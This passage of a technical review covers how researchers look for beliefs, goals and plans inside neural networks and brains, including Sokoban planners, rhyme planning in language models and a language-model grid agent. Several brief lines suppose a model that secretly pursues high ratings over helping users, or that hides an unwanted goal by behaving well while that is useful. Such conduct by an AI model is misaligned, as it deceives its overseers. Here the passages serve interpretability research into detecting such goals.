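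When the experiment was run with the two agents' roles swapped, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 on the beliefs about both agents before any training. A network with random weights still passes along information about its recent inputs, and beliefs depend heavily on those inputs. In the Mess3 example, the approximate rule that attention follows implies that the latest symbol alone accounts for roughly 70 percent of the variation in the belief.

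A high R² is therefore weaker evidence that training has produced a belief state than the improvement in R² during training. In the role-swapped experiment, R² rose to at least 0.998, and across both arrangements the unexplained variation fell by a factor of 40 to 280. Probes for beliefs from unrelated sequences failed throughout. A label-free search also needs a comparison with an untrained network, since a regular shape in the activations could come from the input alone.

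### Searching for beliefs without labels

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find simplexes in a language model without knowing what hidden states it might track. The method has four steps:

1. Take the features of a sparse autoencoder and cluster them into groups whose directions span a low-dimensional subspace.
2. Reconstruct the activations from one group at a time.
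3. Fit simplexes with different numbers of corners to each reconstruction, using a neural network that describes every point as a weighted average of a few extreme points. Keep the groups for which adding corners stops helping after three or more.
4. Test whether the position within the simplex predicts the model's output, and whether changing it changes the output.

Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on five processes of the same types that Shai and colleagues used. Five of the clusters each matched a different process. The R² for predicting the true beliefs from the matching cluster ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.61. The clustering used no labels, but this result came from the best of many settings, including 13 levels of sparsity. An analyst without known beliefs to compare against might have chosen a worse setting.

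Two of the recovered processes were Bloch walks, whose states form a disk instead of a triangle. The clustering step can therefore find groups of related features whether or not they form a simplex. This makes the step more widely useful, but fitting a triangle to a group is then not evidence of three hidden states, because a large enough triangle can enclose any flat cloud of points.

#### Thirteen candidates in Gemma-2-9B

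Levinson then applied the method to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model from Google, using an autoencoder with 16,384 features. The search produced 13 candidate clusters of 4 to 26 features, eleven with three corners and two with four. For comparison, Levinson grouped features at random and found only three groups, called null clusters, that passed the same geometric screening.

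The main test is meant to rule out tiling, in which each feature covers only its own patch of the shape. Levinson used the position within the simplex to predict the log-probabilities of 50 possible next tokens, then made the same prediction from the best single feature in the cluster. If the model represents a mixture of hidden states, the position should predict better than the single feature.

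Five of the 13 candidates passed. Three passed on examples near the corners and four on interior examples, with two passing on both. In the results table, none of the null clusters passed on either set, but according to its caption, one passed on interior examples.

This difference between real and null clusters is suggestive but weak. If we distributed five passes at random among the 16 clusters, all five would go to real clusters about 29 percent of the time. The test was also harder for the null clusters to pass, because two of them had 47 and 51 features, and the position had to predict better than every feature in its cluster. A position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, while a single feature is only one, so two features that cover different patches might together predict as well as the position does. Predicting better than the best single feature therefore doesn't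 fully rule out such patches.

Steering gave less support. Levinson pushed the activations toward a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The eight real clusters that qualified for this test scored 0.12 to 0.42, while the null clusters scored 0.15 to 0.36. Only one real cluster scored higher than every null cluster.

That six-feature cluster was also the only one that both had a steering score and passed the predictive test. Its corners seem to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. But the judge could not reliably recognize text near the second-person corner even without steering, so the evidence mainly concerns the difference between first and third person. Position in the triangle was a worse predictor than the best single feature in the interior, where a mixture of states should matter most.

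A cluster of 26 features gave the clearest result on the predictive test. Its position beat the best single feature for all 50 tokens, both near the corners and in the interior. Levinson could not find a consistent meaning for the corners. The cluster may represent a real variable that is hard to describe from short passages, or combine several unrelated distinctions.

Even a cluster that passed every test would not necessarily contain a belief state. The weights in a mixture of writing styles also add up to 1, but they need not be probabilities that the model updates as evidence arrives. In Mess3, researchers can compare each change in the activations with the exact Bayesian update. Levinson concludes that a similar comparison in ordinary language would require texts in which the hidden variable's value is reliably known.

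## What shape a goal or a plan would have

No formula gives an agent's goals the way Bayesian updating gives the beliefs in Mess3. Researchers looking for goals therefore have to define what a goal is, then work out how the activity vectors would be arranged if an agent had one.

### Definitions

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns its situation into an action. A goal variable is a quantity z, readable from the activity vector, that meets two conditions:

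1. Each value of z specifies an outcome. In the simplest case, as in *General agents contain world models* (2025), an outcome is a set of acceptable states of the world.
2. Changing z from g to g′, with the surroundings unchanged, replaces a policy that tends to bring about g with one that tends to bring about g′. This has to work from many starting points, through different actions where the situation requires them.

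A variable that only triggers a left turn might pass the second condition at one junction but would fail at the next. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) set a similar condition. They also require that the state exist before the action begins and last while the agent carries it out.

*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a proposed sequence of states and actions. A plan variable encodes at least one state or action more than one step ahead, and changing it changes what the agent later does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also requires the plan to shape the steps in between. For example, a language model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose "an" over "a" because "accountant" is coming. By contrast, an early representation of Austin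 in "The capital of Texas is Austin" does not shape the word "is", which would follow anyway.

This requirement excludes futures that are merely predictable. A probe could forecast the output of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the task needs no plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes information a probe can detect from sites where an intervention changes the output.

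### Variables that resemble a goal

Suppose someone tells a delivery robot to fetch a parcel from room 12. The robot's encoding of that instruction is a goal variable only if changing the encoding sends the robot elsewhere. A robot that always returns to its charging dock might also encode "room 12", but that encoding isn't a goal variable because it doesn't affect where the robot goes. Encoded instructions and goals are harder to separate when a model keeps referring back to its instructions. Sen Sharma and colleagues found this in a coding model that recomputed its current aim from the task description instead of carrying it forward.

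A value estimate is a single number for the future reward an agent expects. It can be the same whether a parcel is in room 12 or room 5, and it changes as the robot approaches the parcel. The next action also changes from step to step, and the same action, such as a left turn, can serve many goals.

An agent pursues a subgoal only because it leads to something else, so an experimenter can test for one by removing its use and seeing whether the agent still pursues it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a language-model agent in a grid where a locked door blocked the way to the target. The agent always collected the key. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. The agent treated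 the key mainly as a subgoal, but was still somewhat drawn to it when it had no use.

Finally, the weights alone can produce goal-directed behavior. If they map every location to the next step toward the dock, the robot will reach the dock without any activation that represents it. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulation that an agent with a learned value for each location can solve a navigation task if the rewarded place never changes, but fails if it changes between trials. A goal can also be stored in weights and read out into activity when needed. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026) proposes that fruit flies do this with the direction back to an odor plume, which they store in synaptic strengths.

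### Whether having a goal requires representing it

Philosophers disagree about whether the dock-seeking robot has a goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare theories of desire in *AI Wellbeing*. Dispositionalists hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists require only that attributing the desire makes good sense of the behavior. Neither view requires a particular internal structure, so the robot can have a goal under both. Representationalists require an internal state with the right content, which the robot lacks.

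Even those who require a representation disagree about how long it must last. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that their coding model would satisfy an account, such as Jerry Fodor's, that requires the content to be represented whenever it causes behavior, but not one that requires a single, continuously maintained state.

A search of the activations can therefore fail to find a goal even when the agent has one in the behavioral sense. Behavior is also limited evidence. Arghal and colleagues note that an agent may fail because it lacks skill, and that one with an unwanted goal may behave well while that is useful.

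### The same goal in different forms

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) borrows from linguistics the distinction between a goal's meaning, which is a ranking of policies, and its form, which is whatever encodes that ranking. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but call for nearly the same behavior. In reinforcement learning, doubling every reward or adding a constant to every utility changes the numbers but not the preferences. The activity manifold reflects the form, so two agents with the same goal can have manifolds of different shapes.

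Some goals also can't be expressed as the usual kind of reward. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, each with a red and a blue door that lead to the same place, and its goal is to choose the same color both times. The usual kind of reward would depend only on the current room and door. The combined total for red-red and blue-blue would then equal that for red-blue and blue-red, so the two matching policies can't both score higher than the two mixed ones. Abel and Ho cite a general theorem that such cases exist in every finite environment of the standard type. Labeling each moment with its reward would not capture a goal like this.

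Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question whether the goal is a separate variable at all. They define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. The agent then treats distributions it ranks equally as one state:

S_g = Δ(H)/∼_g.

Here Δ(H) is the set of all such distributions, and ∼_g groups together those that rank equally under goal g. The resulting classes are called telic states. For example, someone who only wants to reach the park can treat six routes there as one state. If the person also wants coffee, the routes split into two states, those that pass a café and those that don't.

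On this view, a change of goal would merge some clusters of activity and split others, rather than move the activity along a goal axis while the map of the world stayed fixed. Amir and colleagues describe their predictions about the brain as speculative. The theory also has a technical difficulty, because it allows a tolerance for differences too small for realistic agents to detect. With a tolerance of 0.05, success rates of 0.50 and 0.54 count as equal, as do 0.54 and 0.58, but 0.50 and 0.58 do not, so the distributions no longer divide into separate classes.

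### Expected shapes

The following shapes assume a direct code, in which similar goals produce similar activity vectors and everything else stays fixed.

| What varies | Expected shape | Pieces, loops, cavities |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the goal relative to the body | Circle | 1, 1, 0 |
| Goal place anywhere in a room | Disc | 1, 0, 0 |
| One of k tasks | k clusters | k, 0, 0 |
| Uncertainty among three goals | Filled triangle | 1, 0, 0 |
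| Route on a map | One cluster per route, in a branching arrangement | Depends on the map and scale |
| Goal direction and heading, varying independently | Torus | 1, 2, 1 |

#### A direction

The fruit fly gives a real example of a goal on a circle. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded from flies walking on a ball in front of a bright bar, which served as a distant landmark. The flies often kept to one bearing for long stretches. Two groups of neurons, the heading cells and the FC2 cells, each had a bump of activity whose position indicated an angle. When the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, the heading bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 bump on average stayed where it was. They analysed only trials in which the fly later turned back to its old bearing, because in those trials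 its goal had presumably not changed.

Stimulating FC2 cells at two places, about half the width of the structure apart, made flies adopt headings that differed by 166 degrees on average. The FC2 angle therefore meets both conditions for a goal variable. It is a direction in the world, and other cells compare it with the heading to signal a left or right turn.

#### A place

If a goal can be anywhere in an open room, its possible positions form a disc, which produces no long bars. A pillar in the middle of the room would add a loop, as obstacles do for place cells.

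The disc doesn't have to preserve distances on the floor. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) encodes a goal as the list of travel times to it from every state. For three cells in a row, the codes are (0, 1, 2), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0). If the shortest route between two spots on opposite sides of a wall takes ten steps, their codes differ by 10 in at least two entries, however thin the wall is.

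Park and colleagues prove that this code contains enough information for an optimal policy, and a learned approximation improved performance across 20 tasks. However, *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that even an exactly optimal goal representation does not reliably improve control. So there is no strong reason to expect every trained agent to adopt this geometry.

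#### A choice or a mixture

A goal that is one of k separate tasks gives k clusters. If the tasks are equally different from one another, the clusters all merge at the same scale, and any other variable with k equally different values would produce the same barcode.

An agent that is unsure which of three goals to pursue could represent the probabilities of the goals as a point in a triangle, like the beliefs in Mess3. If it usually settles on one quickly, most points will lie near the corners and look like three clusters. If it only hesitates between two goals at a time, the points will lie along the edges, which form a loop even though no circular variable is involved.

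A point halfway between two goals is also ambiguous, because it could represent indecision or the combined goal of achieving both. Abel and Ho show that the combined goal needs its own calculation, because the average of the best path to one pair of cheeses and the best path to another pair is not the best path to all of them.

#### A route

Jensen, Doohan and colleagues predict that a planning network has a separate subspace for each future time step, all active at once. Each stable activity pattern represents a whole path. As the agent moves, each planned location shifts one subspace closer to the present. This shift would be more distinctive than a barcode, because the contents of one subspace should reappear in the adjacent one a step later. A memory of recent locations would instead shift away from the present.

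A 3-by-3 grid has six shortest routes between opposite corners, each four moves long. If each subspace has one unit per square, with value 1 for the planned square and 0 for the others, the squared distance between two plans is twice the number of steps at which they differ.

Four of the routes pass through the central square. They differ in which square comes before the center and which comes after it, and these two choices are independent. The four plans form a square with sides of 1.41 and diagonals of 2, so a loop appears at scale 1.41 and fills at scale 2. The other two routes go around the edge of the grid and attach to opposite corners of this square. The loop comes from two yes-or-no choices, but an analyst might mistake it for evidence of an angle. A 10-by-10 grid has 48,620 such routes.

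Recordings from monkeys show a related arrangement. In an experiment that Donnarumma and colleagues simulate, monkeys remembered a sequence of three targets chosen from six arranged in a hexagon. The prefrontal activity had three nearly perpendicular subspaces, one for each position in the sequence, and the targets formed a hexagon in each. If every sequence could occur, including those with repeats, this would give 6³ = 216 points on a 3-torus. The three angles on this torus come from the layout of the targets, so a list of three errands in unrelated places would not produce them.

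#### A goal combined with position or heading

If an agent encodes both its goal and its position, its activity lies on a product of the two shapes. With k tasks and an open room, the product is k separate sheets, one for each task. A goal direction and a heading give a torus if they vary independently.

Heading and goal angles usually don't vary independently, because an agent tends to face its goal. If the two angles were always equal, the activity would trace one diagonal loop on the torus, and the barcode would be that of a circle. Small deviations would widen the loop into a band without adding a second loop. Mussells Pires and colleagues needed the sudden rotations to make the two angles differ. Even then, some cells' tuning curves had gaps, because the flies had not faced every heading for every goal.

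### An agent that always has the same goal

Coverage, one of the five assumptions for getting from a shape to a variable, fails completely if the goal never changes. Suppose the activity vector at step t is

x(t) = u(g) + v(s(t)) + noise,

where u(g) is the contribution of the goal and v(s(t)) that of the current situation. If g is the same throughout, then apart from noise

x(t) − x(t′) = v(s(t)) − v(s(t′)).

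The goal cancels out of every difference and therefore every distance, so the barcode is the same as for an agent with no goal. PCA subtracts the average activity, which includes u(g). A sparse autoencoder with a constant offset can absorb u(g) into that offset, which avoids the penalty for an active feature. More data from the same agent doesn't help, and a probe trained on labels would fail too, because it would have only one label to learn from.

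The contributions might not simply add. Some units could respond to the goal's direction or distance from the agent, which change as the agent moves. An analyst might then notice that the activity is organized around one place, but a bright lamp there could have the same effect, and the analyst couldn't tell the two apart without a second goal. The activity may also not represent the goal at all, since an agent with one fixed goal can rely on its weights to pursue it.

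Giving the agent different tasks changes its instructed goals, which is useful for studying how it represents instructions, but doesn't change any goal it pursues across all the tasks. For example, a language model might carry out every request in order to receive high ratings. Changing the request would then change the subgoal but not the goal of high ratings. An experimenter can also create situations in which helping the user and getting a high rating require different actions. The model's behavior in these situations helps to identify its goal, but the goal still doesn't vary.

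Comparing agents trained toward different goals does vary the goal, but each agent provides only one value. Twelve agents with goal directions 30 degrees apart would at best reproduce the 12-point circle. Networks trained from different random starting weights also have units that don't correspond, so their activity vectors can't be combined directly into one point cloud. Fine-tuning copies of a single network largely avoids this, but someone still has to choose the goals, which amounts to supplying labels, and the copies may also differ in skill or style.

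Checkpoints are copies of a network saved during training. They share the same units, and comparing them does not require choosing any goals. The comparison may reveal a goal that changes during training, but knowledge and skill change over the same period, and the checkpoints all come from a single training run. A goal that settled before the first checkpoint would still be constant across them, so the comparison would not reveal it.

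### Few goals in a long recording

Even a goal that varies may change slowly. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and receives a new random goal at the start of each. The recording contains 100,000 activity vectors but only 1,000 independent values of the goal. If the agent's position becomes unpredictable after about ten steps, the same recording provides roughly 10,000 independent positions.

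Whether 1,000 goals are enough depends on the shape:

| What varies | What 1,000 episodes provide |
|---|---|
| Goal direction | An average gap of 0.36 degrees and a largest gap of about 2.7 degrees |
| Goal place in a room 10 meters square | One goal per 0.1 square meters, or about 30 centimeters apart |
| A task that comes up once in 1,000 episodes on average | A 37 percent chance of never seeing it |
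| Goal direction and heading, in steps of 10 degrees | About 28 episodes per goal direction, to cover 36 headings each |
| Plans of ten moves in four directions | At most 1,000 starting plans out of 1,048,576 |

A goal direction on its own would be well sampled. Without noise, its loop would have a death scale about 37 times its birth scale. Goal direction and heading together are harder to sample. If the agent always faces within 30 degrees of its goal, it covers only a sixth of the torus, and longer episodes of the same behavior won't fill the rest.

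Averaging activity over each episode can help isolate the goal. The goal's contribution stays the same, while the contribution of a variable that takes ten independent values per episode shrinks by a factor of about three. But an agent travels toward its goal, so its average position also depends on the goal and can produce a similar shape. The averages also retain anything else that is fixed for an episode, such as the layout of a maze or the wording of a prompt.

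Statistical tests also have to account for episodes, because neighboring steps share a goal. If a comparison with scrambled data shifts each unit's activity by only a few steps, most of the goal signal stays intact, so the shifts have to be much longer than an episode. For the same reason, a decoder should be tested on whole episodes that it was not trained on.

Subgoals change more often than the overall goal. A thousand coding tasks with four parts each provide 4,000 subgoals, so a search based on variation is likely to find the current part of a task before it finds the overall goal.

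## Goals and plans found inside agents

Goals are easiest to study when they change often, so researchers have used tasks in which an animal or agent pursues several goals in quick succession or faces a new puzzle in every episode. In most of these studies, they chose which variable to look for before they examined the activity.

### Progress toward rewards in mice

El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained 13 mice to collect water at four of the nine platforms in a maze, visiting them in a fixed order and then starting again at the first. Each new task moved the rewards but kept the loop of four. Experienced mice learned this structure. When they reached the fourth reward of a new task for the first time, they took the shortest route back to the first more often than chance, although they had not yet made that trip in that task.

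In recordings from the medial frontal cortex of seven mice, about 74 percent of the neurons responded to goal progress, which is how far the mouse was through the interval between two rewards. A neuron that fired halfway to one reward also fired halfway to the others, whether the trip was long or short. Speed, acceleration, elapsed time and distance did not explain these responses.

Goal progress takes the same values on the way to any reward, so it does not identify the goal. The neurons' information about which places to visit was harder to find. Many neurons also fired most during one of the four stages of the loop, such as the trip from the second reward to the third. When the mouse repeated the same task, 78 percent fired most during the same stage as before, but in a new task only 24 percent did, about the 25 percent expected by chance.

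El-Gaby and colleagues explain this with a model of structured memory buffers. Each group of neurons in the model has an anchor, which is a particular place combined with an early, middle or late point on the way to a reward. Some neurons in the group fire at the anchor, and others fire a fixed fraction of a lap later. In one example, a neuron fired about three quarters of a lap after the mouse collected a reward at platform 6, wherever the mouse was by then. Because the laps repeat, the neuron also fired about a quarter of a lap before the next visit to platform 6, so the same activity can encode both a memory and a plan.

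The researchers chose each neuron's anchor and delay using all but one of the tasks, then tested them on the remaining task. With a lap counted as 360 degrees, 39 percent of the neurons with a preferred stage fired within 45 degrees of the expected position, compared with 25 percent by chance. The model therefore predicted firing better than chance but left many neurons unexplained.

A neuron's activity at its usual point in the lap also predicted whether the mouse would return to the neuron's anchor, up to tens of seconds later. This held after the researchers accounted for the mouse's choices on the previous ten laps. During sleep, neurons with the same anchor were more active together if they were close on the loop, as expected for neurons arranged in a ring. El-Gaby and colleagues did not change the neurons' activity, so their results don't show that the buffers guide the mouse. They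 propose testing this by stimulating selected neurons with light.

#### Why the shape was not enough

The analysis relied on measured behavior from the start. The researchers used the reward times to divide every lap into 360 equal parts, averaged each neuron's activity over laps, and then used UMAP to draw the shape. It looked like a flower with four petals, or five when they used five rewards. As with the maze agent's rings, we learn little from the shape being closed, because the laps repeat. The petals are more informative, because they reflect similar activity at the same point on the way to different rewards.

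The flower shows one task at a time, not the separate buffers. El-Gaby and colleagues argue that no drawing of this kind could show them. Combining nine places with three points on the way to a reward gives at least 27 anchors, and every moment corresponds to a position in many buffers at once. They note that a grid-cell torus appears only with more than 100 neurons from one module, and that the frontal cortex seems to have far more groups than the entorhinal cortex has grid modules. Finding a single buffer's ring in the same way would require recording orders of magnitude more neurons than is now possible.

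A goal may be easier to separate when it stays fixed during a run. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026) recorded from rats in one maze with different sets of goals. The hippocampus encoded the current set along a direction largely at right angles to the dimensions that encoded position. The activity therefore formed several aligned copies of the map, much like the separate sheets expected when an agent encodes both its position and its task.

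This study also included a causal test, in which the researchers silenced the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that carries the same signal. The copies moved closer together, and the activity sequences that preceded each run became less biased toward the goal. The researchers knew which runs to compare because they had set the goals themselves.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable. Three studies examined the same type of recurrent network playing it. The network has three layers and runs each one three times before every move. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers, called channels, for each square in each layer. Its training is model-free, meaning its designers did not give it a component for predicting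 the results of its moves.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guessed that a model-free agent in a box-pushing game would plan one square at a time. They trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the player would next enter a square, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe chose among up, down, left, right and never. The labels came from what the agent did later in the same episode, so nobody had to annotate the boards, but the researchers still had to choose which parts of the agent's future behavior to predict.

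The probes had only 160 weights each but were far more accurate than similar probes given the board instead of the activations. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the activation probes' input hardly helped, so the network stores the information square by square. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew from both ends, and the network sometimes dropped one that led nowhere. The predictions kept improving if the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving.

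Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses these paths by designing 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 25 with a short and a long route for a box. Rotating and reflecting the levels gave 200 of each kind. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers edited the hidden state by adding the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. With edits to the third layer, the agent solved 98.8 percent of the player levels and 80.6 percent of the box levels by the long route. With edits of similar size from untrained probes, it did so in 27.8 percent of the player levels and 4.1 percent of the box levels.

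These edits usually changed the whole route, not just one move. But the researchers had to repeat the "never" edit at every step, so this is weaker evidence than if they had rewritten the plan once and the agent had carried it out.

#### Predicting a plan and controlling it

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested more variables and used harder, standard levels. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they changed the hidden state h to

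h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

where p is the probe's weights for the desired answer and α is the score they wanted that answer to reach. This is the smallest change that raises the score to α, and it does nothing if the score is already high enough.

| Variable | Prediction score (F1, percent) | Edits that worked, average (percent) | Edits that worked, best case (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
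| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The best-case measure for directions counts a success if the researchers could redirect the box or player in any of the three other directions without an obvious dead end. The box probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

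The next target is the most goal-like of the four variables, and editing it had the smallest effect. The network may not store it separately, since a path that ends at a target already specifies which target comes next. The edits may also have been too local, because Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square of the box, target or player. They suggest that contradictory information on other squares may explain some of the failures. The next-box probe scored higher than the player probe but had even less effect on behavior, so a probe's score can be a misleading guide to its effect.

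The same study also examined why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level, and the box plan improved about 60 percent faster during them than at comparable moments. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent therefore seems to circle to give itself more time to compute.

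#### Reading the plan from the weights

Bush and colleagues thought the network was searching through possible plans and evaluating them. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it gave each plan a value and chose the one with the highest value, although they had low confidence in this conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly resolved the question in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by studying the network's connections.

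The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye and found they didn't need probes. In 59 channels, high activity at a square meant that a box or the player would later leave that square in a particular direction. When they erased what these channels had retained from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3 percent.

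The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan:

1. The input layers activate squares next to boxes and targets, which starts short pieces of path.
2. Other weights extend each piece by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favor straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it.
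4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Alternatives compete inside the network as pieces of path, not as complete plans with separate values. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. They also made the extending weights 1.4 times as strong, which let the network solve a 40-by-40 level after training only on 10-by-10 boards. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

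Editing the channels directly worked better than editing along the probes' directions. Direct edits succeeded in 86.3 percent of cases for boxes and 53.2 percent for the player, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 percent for probe edits. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also using channels that correlate with the plan but don't control it. Ehrlich and colleagues had the same difficulty with probes for belief states.

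#### The plan without the goal

The three studies found plans, but the network doesn't need a variable for the agent's overall goal of putting every box on a target. That goal never changes, and the weights that start paths at boxes and targets have the same effect in every level. The agent's preference for short routes is even harder to see in the activations. Training penalized every step, but the activity along a path doesn't weaken as the path gets longer. The network tends to choose a short path because its two ends meet sooner, so searching the activations for a variable that represents path length as a penalty wouldn't reveal how the network finds short routes.

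The *Path Channels* study presents this network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues an objective through internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but the evidence about the objective comes from the weights and behavior, because nobody decoded a goal that varied.

Earlier, in 2023, Ulisse Mini and others reported that a few channels in a maze-solving network tracked the location of its goal. In 2024, Erik Jenner and others found evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that plays chess. Bush and colleagues note that Jenner's team did not investigate whether the network can plan in a wider sense.

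### Planned rhymes in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet, it often selects a candidate rhyme word before it starts the line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, which is possible because a language model writes one token at a time.

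The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce the output of part of each layer as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 30 million. They then traced which features contributed to a given word. This method has given them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

In the main example, the first line ends with "grab it", and the model ends the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the model became more likely to end the second line with "green". The same edit at any other token had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. For example, the "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit.

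In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted the "rabbit" or "green" feature at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word in 70 percent of cases. It often rewrote the whole line to make the word fit. These features therefore meet the definition of a plan variable. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the dictionary lacks features for some of the planned words.

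The dictionary required no labels. The researchers named its features by reading the texts that activate them and grouped related ones by hand. A feature for a future word is unusually easy to recognize this way because it also activates on that word in ordinary text.

#### Do other models plan rhymes?

Other researchers have since looked for planned rhymes in openly available models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, at more than ten sizes (*Where's the Plan?*). In all three families, a linear probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when the researchers replaced activations with those from other prompts, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

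*What's the plan?* found that steering could change the rhyme in many models, and could also change the answer to a question. Steering shows that a model responds to an inserted rhyme, while replacing activations tests whether the model depends on the information it normally stores in them. A model could respond to an inserted rhyme even if it normally chooses its rhymes only when it reaches the rhyming word.

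*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter test for planning, in which the planned word must also influence the words leading up to it. Some models pass this test in simple cases, such as the earlier accountant example. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore be unusual, or the methods may differ in what they can detect.

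### A language-model agent on a grid

Rhyming requires only a short plan. Arghal and colleagues looked for longer plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through the text-based grids described earlier. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side, and the agent received the whole grid at every step, including its own position and the goal.

The researchers trained a small nonlinear network to predict from the activations whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It classified around 70 percent of squares correctly, reaching 75.7 percent on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. It tended to mark several squares around the goal instead of one, but its best guess was typically within two steps of the true location. Accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent after the model had written out its reasoning, perhaps because the model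 had shifted from describing the grid to choosing an action.

On average, 57.9 percent of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that the agent sometimes pursued the right goal with a faulty map. However, on an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring an agent closer to its goal, so an inaccurate decoded map could make many wrong moves look right by chance.

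A second decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66.5 percent of the time using activations from after the reasoning, and 41.5 percent using activations from before it. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions. With them, the decoder got the first five moves all right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

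That comparison is too easy, because agents often keep going in the same direction. If the agent repeated its previous move 70 percent of the time, for example, a decoder with 41.5 percent accuracy on the first move could use that prediction for all five moves and be right in about 10 percent of cases (0.415 × 0.7⁴). The result is better evidence that the model represents its general direction than that it has a detailed plan.

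The causal tests were mostly negative. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at a time at the tokens where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced all layers at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the last token before the action. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it does not locate an internal goal. The probes found the goal's location, as we would expect when the prompt states it, but nobody has shown that the agent uses the representation they found to choose its actions.

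### Reasoning behaviors and planted objectives

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, tried to identify a model's reasoning behaviors without specifying them first. They split a small reasoning model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems into steps. Without using labels, they then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the activations at the end of each step.

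To interpret the features, the researchers had GPT-5 classify each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (trying a different approach) or something else. Features that were most active during reflection had similar directions, as did those for backtracking. The researchers averaged the reflection features into one direction and used it for steering. On competition problems, the number of reflection steps ranged from 58.6 with the strongest suppression to 166.9 with the strongest amplification, compared with 90.5 without steering. The direction also worked on science and logic questions.

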